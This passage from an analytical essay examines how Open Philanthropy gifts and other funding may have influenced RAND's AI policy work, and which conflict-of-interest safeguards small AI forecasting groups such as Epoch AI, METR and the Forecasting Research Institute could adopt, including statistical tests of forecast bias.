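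Politico reported that some of RAND's staff also worried about its objectivity, and The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* mentions accusations inside RAND that the organization was pushing an effective-altruist agenda. Some staff now feared that a funder would damage RAND's reputation, whereas during the Vietnam War many had feared that outspoken colleagues would lose it a funder.

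The House Science Committee also questioned a planned AI safety partnership at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the order had told to research safety testing. According to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023), the committee was concerned about the influence of research from groups like RAND. DailyAI is a small news site, and its report is weak evidence of what the committee thought about RAND in particular.

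### Senator Cruz's letter

Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024, less than eight weeks before a presidential election. He blamed Vice President Kamala Harris for what he saw as a plan to control speech through AI regulation. The Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role in AI Czar Harris' Censorship* (2024) lists his five requests. He wanted to know what RAND had done on the order, which federal grants and contracts it had for work on AI or misinformation, and who at RAND had been paid by another organisation for their work there. The request about pay was a good one, because a donor who pays one researcher's salary may influence that researcher more than a donor who gives to the whole institution.

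Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning firms like Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. A year earlier, Fortune (2023) had relayed a Politico report that more carefully described it as "tied to" leading AI firms. Those ties included Moskovitz's investment and Muehlhauser's board seat. Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, was also married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had sat on OpenAI's board until 2021.

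Cruz also described Matheny as one of five current members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects some of the company's directors. He cited Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 announcement that lists Matheny among the initial trustees. But Matheny had left in December 2023, nine months before the letter. A comment under Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) quotes Anthropic's explanation that he stepped down to preempt conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work.

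A more accurate letter would have been harder to answer, because it could have pointed out that RAND's president was a trustee of Anthropic, a company the order would regulate, both when RAND's staff advised on the order and when Open Philanthropy made its largest gift. Anthropic calls its trustees "financially disinterested", so a conflict check that looked only for shares would have missed the position, but trustees have real power over the company's board.

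Cruz's example of a tie to OpenAI was weaker. Tasha McCauley, who had a part-time post at RAND, had left OpenAI's board ten months before the letter. His footnote cites a news report about OpenAI responding to warnings from former board members, so they were not promoting the company's interests.

Cruz argued that the order protected established AI companies. Reporting rules can do that because their cost is largely fixed. If reporting costs $2 million a year, that is 0.2 percent of a $1 billion budget and 10 percent of a $20 million one. But a company with $20 million is much less likely to develop a model powerful enough to be covered. Whether Anthropic stood to gain depends on how many smaller rivals the rules would have covered, and Cruz gave no estimate.

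He also pointed out that the order included all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. If so, RAND had stated its position publicly, where anyone could dispute it, about six weeks before Biden signed the order. The match suggests that RAND was influential, but it is not evidence either way on whether Open Philanthropy influenced RAND.

Much of Cruz's letter was unrelated to gifts. He objected to two Department of Homeland Security contracts for research on false information, and treated them as signs that RAND shared the Biden administration's agenda. Contract work can therefore also damage trust when a critic dislikes the client.

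### After the letter

President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Cruz became chairman of the committee and then investigated another nonprofit, the Future of Privacy Forum, over its support for the order, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*.

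Federal agencies kept funding RAND after its critics took power. RAND's revenue from contracts and grants was almost the same in fiscal 2025 as the year before, and the federal share rose. Some of those contracts probably dated from before the letter, so a slower loss of business is still possible.

The ideas in the order also outlasted it. In June 2026 Trump issued a new order on AI, which Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called "a rehash of proposals" from the 2023 order and other sources (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026). Warner had a political reason to say so. But if he was right, an administration that had revoked the 2023 order still found some of its ideas useful, which makes it less likely that they served only RAND's donors.

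Reporters have kept examining Matheny's earlier career. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published documents showing that, while working at the White House, he had brought in a CSET colleague, Ben Buchanan, to work on AI policy. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month, so the documents don't show a donor paying for a White House adviser. Buchanan said he had followed all ethics rules.

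Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in 2025. That year, Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

Readers outside Washington may be more concerned about RAND's long history of working for the US government than about its newest donors. In Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators*, a journalist looking for trustworthy sources on AI risk turned to a recent RAND report at a friend's suggestion. The journalist described RAND as closely tied to the US government and its military and intelligence agencies. Some of the report's assumptions about existential risk were hard for the journalist to follow, but some of its recommendations seemed sensible.

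### How the gifts differed from contracts

No client set a question for the gift money or expected a product. Matheny could have used the research fund to pay for a paper arguing that fears of an AI catastrophe are exaggerated, and Open Philanthropy would have had no contractual right to delay it. Formally, RAND had more freedom than under its 1946 Air Force contract, which named a subject.

However, each gift provided this freedom for only a short time. Open Philanthropy made at least five of its gifts between April 2023 and May 2025, whereas a sponsor's agreement with a federal research center can run for five years. Open Philanthropy therefore had frequent chances to stop giving, and RAND's managers knew it had a strong view on AI risk and what that view was.

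Giving one person discretion over the money created another weakness. VentureBeat reported that gifts, including some from Open Philanthropy, had paid for the report on model weights, and Matheny was one of its five authors. If the money came from funds he controlled, he was in effect approving his own study. RAND's managers and internal reviewers work for him, so objecting would have been awkward for them. The subject also mattered to Anthropic, whose security chief told VentureBeat that protecting its model weights was his top priority, though the report may have been right about the importance of protecting them.

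Even if every researcher is sincere and the donor changes no one's mind, the donor's choice of whom to fund reduces what a reader can learn from the researchers' advice. Suppose a reader thinks a proposed reporting rule is equally likely to be good or bad. If a group with no particular leaning recommends 80 percent of good rules and 30 percent of bad ones, its recommendation should raise the reader's confidence that the rule is good to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.30), or about 73 percent. If a donor instead funds a group whose members already favor such rules, and who recommend 95 percent of the good ones and 85 percent of the bad ones, its recommendation should raise the reader's confidence only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.85), or about 53 percent.

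It is hard to know which of these groups RAND resembles more. One sign would be donor-funded work that the donor has no particular reason to like. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (2026), a RAND paper partly funded by gifts, starts from experts' strong disagreement about how fast AI will progress and how risky it is. It recommends that governments aim for resilience, the ability to withstand shocks and recover, a goal that would make sense whether or not a catastrophe is likely.

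Matan Chorev, who runs the RAND division responsible for much of its AI work, has views that sound closer to Open Philanthropy's. In RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026), he says that transformative change may come "very soon" and that failing to prepare could be catastrophic for humanity. He also warns against assuming that everything changes overnight, and expects the United States and China to find it harder than they hoped to turn AI into geopolitical dominance. He came to RAND from a career in diplomacy and national security, and may hold these views regardless of who funds the division's research.

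### RAND's AI center

RAND now does much of this research at its Center on AI, Security, and Technology. The center grew out of the Technology and Security Policy Center and the Meselson Center, both of which Open Philanthropy had helped fund. Its subjects include AI's demand for electricity and computing power, the security of AI systems, and the use of AI to create biological weapons. According to RAND, much of the center's research is "independently initiated and supported by donors".

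"Independently initiated" means that no client asked for the study, but doesn't identify who paid for it. Readers of a RAND study for the Army can see that the Army paid. But the funding note on the resilience paper credits income from RAND's operations and gifts from unnamed supporters, so a reader can't tell whether Open Philanthropy paid for all of it or none. Outsiders would need the donors' names to check RAND's claim that its research is free of bias.

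RAND has found other donors for this work. In April 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) named it among 13 recipients of $10 million in grants for the security of AI and other emerging technologies. RAND's grant was not one of the two major ones, so it was probably less than $1 million.

A much larger sum came through the Audacious Project, a TED initiative that pools money from several donors. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint project between RAND and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. About $17 million was for METR, presumably leaving about $21 million for RAND. RAND's *Canary* adds that RAND supports related research with its own discretionary funds.

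Canary aims to assess AI systems before their developers release them. Matheny calls it RAND's first project to assess systems still in development. Pooling the money should reduce any single donor's influence, unless the donors all hold the same views. But developers could influence Canary without funding it, because testing an unreleased model requires its developer's permission. A developer that disliked one assessment could refuse access for the next.

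### The forecasting program

RAND also ran a public forecasting program for about two years. It began as Foretell at CSET, the center Matheny had founded. In 2022 it became INFER, which a University of Maryland laboratory and the company Cultivate Labs ran with seed funding from Open Philanthropy. RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) announced in February 2024 that the program was moving to RAND. The announcement doesn't name a funder for the RAND years.

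Cultivate Labs ran the platform, where anyone could give probabilities for future events. RAND combined the answers into crowd forecasts and used them in its policy research. The RAND Forecasting Initiative chose its topics, including which countries would lead in AI, with "various stakeholders in the U.S. Government". Government officials therefore had a say in the questions, as a client would, but could not easily influence the answers, because these came from a large crowd. In May 2025, RAND still hoped to make the initiative the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025).

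By August 2026 RAND had closed the program, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative website had become a read-only archive with no explanation of the closure. The site lists 3,433 forecasters, 200,901 forecasts and 409 published questions over seven seasons, including the years before RAND took over.

The archive ranks forecasters by relative Brier score. A Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecaster's probabilities and what happened, so someone who gave an 80 percent chance to an event that happened scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 on that question. The relative version compares a forecaster's score with other people's on the same questions.

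Forecasting records gave readers a way to judge a researcher without knowing who funded him. RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* interviews Lennart Heim, who studied AI computing power at RAND from 2024 to 2025 and had one of the platform's best records. Someone who distrusted RAND's donors could still take his accuracy into account, although his record on short-term questions is a weaker guide to whether he is right about AI in ten years.

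The archive has scores for 298 questions, more than enough to measure the crowd's overall calibration, though the questions also cover geopolitics and other policy subjects. The other 111 published questions have no score. Some may have been badly worded or canceled, but any that were still open when the program closed will never count toward anyone's record. Long-range questions about AI are the most likely to have been still open.

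RAND still works on forecasting. According to a summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a RAND report of March 2026 found that several methods pointed to an earlier arrival of AI with broadly human-level abilities, often in the 2030s, but that the infrastructure for such forecasts was still immature. In *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) propose that intelligence analysts use forecasting to supplement their existing methods, but the public will rarely see how accurate those forecasts are.

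## Which safeguards can an AI forecasting group copy?

An AI forecasting group of 10 to 50 people can copy most of RAND's safeguards. The easiest, such as conflict screening and firm publication terms, mainly take staff time. Long-term funding and a wide range of clients are harder to copy, because most people willing to pay for AI forecasts have a financial stake in AI or strong opinions about it. Forecasters also have a safeguard that policy analysts mostly lack, because their forecasts can eventually be checked against events.

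### Epoch AI and OpenAI

Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI and forecasts its progress, comes closest to RAND's mix of contracts and gifts. Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Our Funding*, which lists donations of $70,000 or more, shows about $47.8 million in grants from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, nearly half of it in the final month. These grants make up more than 95 percent of the donations with published amounts, about the share that the Air Force once had of RAND's outside funding. Epoch AI depends on Coefficient Giving somewhat less than this suggests, because it also earns money from clients.

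Since 2024, Epoch AI has worked with organizations including four AI developers (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic), the British government, the EU AI Office, a research institute for the electric power industry, and the investment firms Sequoia and Bridgewater. It also sells AI market forecasts to businesses, according to its *Work with our experts*.

The contract that caused the most trouble was for FrontierMath, a test of hundreds of original and extremely hard mathematics problems, whose development OpenAI funded. Forecasters use such tests to track AI progress, so it matters who can see the problems. If a developer trained a model on them, the model's high score would reveal little about its ability.

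The contract barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until about the time OpenAI launched o3, so Epoch could not be open with the mathematicians writing the problems. OpenAI had access to much of the set and, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025), had only a "verbal agreement" with Epoch not to train on the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, maintained that the test's integrity was intact but admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder. "Our mathematicians deserved to know who might have access to their work," he wrote. Outsiders had to take his word about the test's integrity because the promise not to train on the problems was not in writing.

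Epoch now promises to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry. Before accepting work, it asks whether it can publish the results and will have full editorial independence. It has kept working with OpenAI, which appears on its 2026 list for an audit of FrontierMath's data. The new policy would have prevented the secrecy of the first contract. But Epoch publishes exact amounts for most donors and none for clients, so readers can't tell what share of its income comes from OpenAI.

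### METR's refusal of developers' money

METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, and many forecasters rely on this measurement. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It takes no payment for assessing the risks of their models, and it refuses donations made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction.

METR's rule on gifts from AI developers' employees used to be looser. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to such gifts if they made up less than half of its funding and did not come from senior decision-makers. She gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives. An employee who owns shares in a developer has much the same interest as the developer, so the stricter rule closed a gap.

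METR still depends on developers for model access and free tokens, the units in which developers bill for model use. It discloses this help but not its value. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports criticism of METR's ties to the large AI companies, where some of its staff used to work.

Refusing developers' money also makes METR depend on donors, who may own shares in AI companies. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund METR through foundations. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the claim without checking it. METR names neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving among its funders, though its list ends with "many others". Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares, with "no personal benefit" to him. That is a good answer to the charge that he profits,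 but the foundation can still give away more money when Anthropic does well. This concern applies more directly to Epoch, whose main funder draws on Moskovitz's fortune.

METR can afford its rule because donors have been generous. In August 2026, its *Updates* announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Even so, Barnes wrote that METR must hire people who might otherwise work for AI developers, and that fundraising limits how many it can pay.

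Apollo Research, which also tests AI systems, instead asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses any fee that depends on the result and any grant or investment from a company it evaluates.

### The Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project

The Forecasting Research Institute runs experiments on forecasting and a panel of AI experts who regularly predict how the technology will develop. Most of its known money comes from Open Philanthropy, whose *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting* records $6.3 million over three years and whose *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records $1.07 million over two. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) records another $10.08 million over three years. The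 panel's first paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), credits Open Philanthropy and a second donor, Craig Falls, so its readers know who paid for it, unlike readers of RAND's paper on AI resilience.

The funder chose some of the institute's subjects. The largest grant was partly for estimating existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and finding early warning signs of them.

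The AI Futures Project is a seven-person group known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. Its money comes mainly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic fund, and from "a major individual donor" whom its website does not name, so readers can't check whether that donor owns shares in AI companies. In September 2025 the group reported $1.44 million from the fund and $3.05 million from private donors (AI Futures Project, 2025). Unlike Epoch, the group also publishes recommendations to US policymakers, so its donors are paying for advocacy as well as forecasts.

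### Core funding for several years

RAND's safeguards require either money or staff time, and both are scarce in a small group. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives the research nonprofit's 2026 budget as $4.1 million with about 13 full-time staff, or $5.1 million with 16. Both work out to about $320,000 per person a year, including overhead. At that rate, a group of 10 would cost about $3.2 million a year, a group of 15 about $4.8 million, and a group of 50 about $16 million.

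A federal agency can commit itself to a research center for up to five years. A foundation could make a similar commitment to a forecasting group of any size. The foundation would bear most of the burden, since it would have to promise $24 million to support the group of 15 for five years and could not easily move the money if the work turned out badly. Three years is more realistic, and the Forecasting Research Institute already has grants of that length.

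The group could improve on the federal arrangement by staggering its grants. Suppose three funders each give the 15-person group $1.6 million a year for three years, and one grant ends each year. An unwelcome forecast then puts at most a third of the next year's income at risk. With a single funder, the whole budget would be at risk at each renewal. Staggering helps less if the three funders hold the same opinions about AI.

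A foundation can't replace the special access to data that a federal sponsor provides, because AI developers hold most of the data that forecasters would want. But forecasters can manage without it more easily than RAND's bomber analysts could. Epoch AI's *What is Epoch* describes the group's tracking of AI models and hardware as open-source intelligence, meaning that it works from public information. Forecasters who don't need a developer's files are less vulnerable to losing access to them.

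### A bar on competing work

RAND refuses money from firms whose main business is supplying the Defense Department, and its federal centers may not bid against private firms. The closest equivalent for an AI forecasting group would be to refuse developers' money, as METR does. This would be easier for a forecasting group in one respect, because METR needs the developers' cooperation to do its work and a forecaster usually doesn't. Some groups would lose a lot of revenue, though. Epoch, for example, would have had to find another funder for FrontierMath.

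A group that can't afford to refuse developers' money could follow Apollo's rules. A fee for one finished job creates less obligation than an open-ended gift. But Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many assessors are small enough to become dependent on regular contracts with one AI company. They cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and overlooked signs of fraud. A group could limit this risk by capping the share of its income that any one developer may supply. With a 5 percent cap, the group of 15 could accept up to $240,000 a year from each developer.

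A forecasting group also faces a conflict of interest that RAND's centers mostly avoid. Investors will pay to see a forecast before anyone else, so a group that sells private forecasts has a reason to hold back its best work from the public. Epoch has handled some private work by giving the client a short confidential report and publishing the data behind it. A stricter rule would make every paid forecast public after, say, six months.

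In the federal system, the sponsor enforces these limits, since it must approve a center's outside work. In a small group, the board would have to enforce them, and it could do that well only if most of its members were not donors.

### Conflict screening

Even a group of 10 can screen its staff for outside interests. RAND needs software to track its staff, but a small group needs only a yearly form, a spreadsheet and a few days of someone's time.

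It is hard for a forecasting group to decide what to do about the conflicts of interest it finds. Many people who understand AI have worked for a developer, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that they often hold shares they can't sell for some time after leaving. Apollo removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from its evaluation of that company, which works for a test of one company's model. But a forecast of total AI spending affects the value of every AI company, so a group that followed the same rule would have to remove everyone who owns AI shares. If 4 of its 15 people do, it would lose more than a quarter of its staff for that forecast, possibly including those who know the subject best. It would do better to keep them on the forecast, disclose their holdings in the report, and require them to sell when they can.

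The group's own investments need the same safeguards. Epoch keeps part of its diversified portfolio in semiconductor and AI stocks so that it has more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is sensible financial planning, but it gives Epoch a small stake in the boom it forecasts. Epoch could easily publish the size of the holding.

A good form would also ask about job offers from AI developers and about the group's funders, which federal conflict forms leave out. A federal center reports its conflicts to its sponsor. In a small group, the director should not be the only reader of the forms, because he knows everyone and may own the same shares. Two groups could review each other's forms with a few days' work a year.

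### Outside review

RAND can send a draft for review to colleagues who did not work on it. In a forecasting group of 15, almost everyone will have already discussed the forecast, so the reviewers have to come from outside. Hiring two specialists for three days each at $1,500 a day would cost $9,000 per review. Reviewing ten major reports a year would cost $90,000, or about 2 percent of the budget.

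The choice of reviewer matters more than the fee. At RAND, Air Force specialists sometimes comment on drafts. A forecasting group has no such client, but it could ask a forecaster who has publicly made a different prediction to review the report, and publish the review alongside it. That reviewer would look for mistakes that the group's friends might miss.

Readers can also review a report after it is published. When the Forecasting Research Institute introduced its expert panel, readers found a mistake in how the report had presented one question. Comments under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* call the problem "metaprediction", or asking people to predict other people's judgments. Suppose a panelist is sure that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. If the survey asks what share will call it rapid, she answers 25 percent, although she puts the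 chance of rapid progress near zero. A report that presented her answer as her own probability would mislead readers. The institute revised the report and its announcement.

The institute lost very little by making this correction, which depended on readers seeing how the question was worded. The two reviewers of RAND's marijuana study missed the gap in its data, presumably because they read only the draft. A forecasting group should therefore publish its data, questions and calculations with each report. It can't rely on readers alone to catch errors, though, since they are likely to examine a famous forecast much more closely than a dull one.

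### Publication by default

The Army's rule for RAND would work well as a clause in a private contract. The client would get 30 days to correct errors about the past and remove its own confidential data. It could not change a projection or block the report, and the group would publish on day 31 if the client had not responded. A lawyer could write the clause once for use with every client.

The FrontierMath case suggests also naming the client publicly as soon as both sides sign and putting any promise about data use in writing.

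These terms would lose the group some clients. Epoch prefers work that it can publish but makes exceptions, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics. A group that does the same could still keep a public register with one line for each commission, giving the date, the question, the client and whether the forecast has been published. If a company commissioned three forecasts and released only the highest, readers could then see that two others existed and ask about them.

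Apollo, by contrast, treats every new project as private until somebody makes the case for releasing it, because its research could help people do harm. A forecast of chip demand rarely carries that danger, so a forecasting group has less reason for secrecy than a group that tests models. A forecast of when AI will be able to help design a biological weapon might be an exception.

### A reserve

RAND's unrestricted net assets equal about five and a half months of spending. For the group of 15, six months of spending would be $2.4 million, which would take ten years to save at 5 percent of its budget each year. A larger group saving at the same rate would take just as long, since its spending grows with its income.

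Most grant money can't go into a reserve because the funder may reclaim whatever the group doesn't spend, so the reserve would have to come from fees or unconditional gifts. Epoch says it puts its profits from paid work back into its mission, mostly by subsidizing public research. A similar group could save part of those profits instead. Federal sponsors negotiate how much a research center may retain. A single donor could take the sponsor's place for a forecasting group and help more, by making one gift to the reserve and letting the group decide when to use it.

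A reserve for this purpose should not be in AI stocks. Suppose the group of 15 keeps half of its $2.4 million in AI stocks, and they lose 60 percent of their value in a crash. The reserve falls to $1.68 million, which covers about four months instead of six. The group's clients would also be cutting their budgets and some of its donors would be poorer, so the group would be short of money even if it had forecast the crash correctly.

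### Many clients

Of RAND's safeguards, its long list of clients will be the hardest for small groups to copy. If each client takes four weeks of staff time a year for negotiation and reporting, beyond the research itself, ten clients would take 40 weeks. That is about 8 percent of total staff time in a group of 10 and less than 2 percent in a group of 50.

A few payers who want different answers would protect a small group better than ten who want the same one. A developer raising money may like a high forecast of demand for data centers, but an electricity company that builds power plants based on that forecast will lose money if the customers don't come. Epoch's clients include both kinds of company.

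Its donors are much more concentrated. By the measure applied earlier to RAND's clients, Epoch's published donations are equivalent to about 1.1 equal donors. Having several groups doesn't solve the problem, because they share funders. Coefficient Giving is the main known supporter of both Epoch and the Forecasting Research Institute, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported Epoch, METR and the AI Futures Project. Agreement among all four groups is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their funders were unrelated. A new donor who was skeptical of AI risk, or uninterested in it, would add more independence than another donor from the same circle.

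### Keeping score

RAND can seldom show that its advice was right, because nobody sees what would have happened if the client had ignored it. A forecaster's record is easier to check. Suppose a group makes 40 independent forecasts at 70 percent, and 20 of the events happen. If the forecasts were well calibrated, about 28 should have happened. The actual rate of 50 percent is 20 percentage points too low, and the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/40), or about 7 points. A shortfall this large would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time, so the group's forecasts were almost certainly too high.

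Smaller tilts take far more forecasts to detect. The number needed for a gap of *d* to reach 1.96 standard errors is 1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3/*d*².

| Average tilt | Independent forecasts needed at 70 percent |
|---|---|
| 20 points | 21 |
| 10 points | 81 |
| 5 points | 323 |
| 2 points | 2,017 |

A group that settled 40 questions a year would need about eight years to reach 323. Even then, the test would detect a true 5-point tilt only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 675 forecasts.

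The outcomes of AI forecasts are also rarely independent, so the formula for clients whose decisions move together applies to them too. If the outcomes have a correlation of just 0.05, 40 forecasts carry about as much information as 14 independent ones. The standard error rises to about 12 points, and the 20-point gap is no longer clear evidence of a tilt. More questions about the same few years would barely help, because at that correlation no number of them is worth more than 20 independent ones. To get stronger evidence, the group has to forecast different subjects over many years.

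Forecasts can tilt in a client's favor even if the client had no influence, because the forecasters may have been too optimistic. A better test compares questions on which the client gains from a high forecast with questions on which it has no interest. Suppose the group makes 40 forecasts of each kind, all at 70 percent, and 20 events happen in the first set and 28 in the second. The 20-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it is suggestive but could still be chance.

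Comparing groups gives a quicker answer. Suppose a group paid by a developer and a group with no such client both answer 30 questions. The paid group's probabilities average 6 points higher, and the difference has a standard deviation of 10 points across questions. The standard error is 10/√30, or about 1.8 points, so the groups clearly disagree. The comparison can't show which group is right, or whether the paid group held the same opinions before the developer hired it. Anyone running it now would also have to find a second group with different funders.

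Some of the questions for such a comparison already exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round in which the institute asked its expert panel for predictions about AI research and development, technology companies' valuations and hiring, and large-scale infrastructure construction. A group with different funders could answer the same questions, and readers could compare the two sets of answers.

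None of these tests works on a single forecast for 2035. If a group gives an event a 70 percent chance, a rival gives it 50, and the event happens, the evidence favors the group by a ratio of only 0.7 to 0.5. A reader who had thought both equally credible should now be about 58 percent confident in the group's number over the rival's. The group can help by forecasting intermediate steps, such as spending in 2027 and electricity use in 2029. But it could be accurate on every step that people can check soon and still slant its forecasts for the years after 2030.

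A group of any size can score its forecasts, since someone only has to write clear questions and record the answers. That person should work outside the group, because forecasters who pick their own questions can improve their records by choosing easy ones. Government officials helped choose topics for RAND's forecasting program, and another group or a public forecasting platform could do the same for a small group. The closure of RAND's program showed that records also need to outlive the organisation that keeps them. Forecasters can take their individual records with them. For example, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project ranks second on the RAND program's all-time list.

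### Can the model work without a government buyer?

Skeptics could argue that RAND's rules worked because its main client, the Air Force, had no commercial stake in the answer. The Air Force had tax money to spend every year, and it risked losing a war if it believed something false. An AI developer's value depends heavily on what investors expect. Protos reports that Anthropic raised money in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. A thousandth of that is $965 million, about 19 times the total of the donations that Epoch lists since 2022. One forecast would rarely move a valuation that far, but a developer could pay for many forecasts out of a very small gain. On this view, a group that copied RAND's conflict forms and publication rules while relying on developers' money would only make paid forecasts look respectable.

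The argument is right about the size of the commercial interests and the stability of public money. Governments could fill part of the gap. The EU AI Office already buys technical help from METR and advice from Epoch, and Britain's AI Security Institute helps fund METR. But governments now compete with each other over AI, so they are not neutral about its future either.

RAND's history also shows that a buyer without a commercial stake can still want a particular answer. The Air Force wanted bombers, and it rewarded Leon Gouré's reports on Vietnam with more work. RAND's analysts were safest when the government was divided, or when a broad contract let them change the question. Neither condition required a disinterested client. An AI forecasting group could reproduce some of that division by working for both an electricity company and an AI developer, and a broad grant could give its forecasters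 similar freedom to change the question.

A private contract can restrain a funder even more firmly than a government regulation. The Army can rewrite on its own the regulation in which it promises not to block critical reports, whereas a client can't change a signed contract without the group's consent. But a contract is harder to enforce, because an agency that breaks its own rules may have to answer to Congress, while a group of 15 people is unlikely to sue a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The group can avoid most lawsuits by keeping the finished forecast itself, with the right to publish on day 31, so that a client would have to go to court to stop it.
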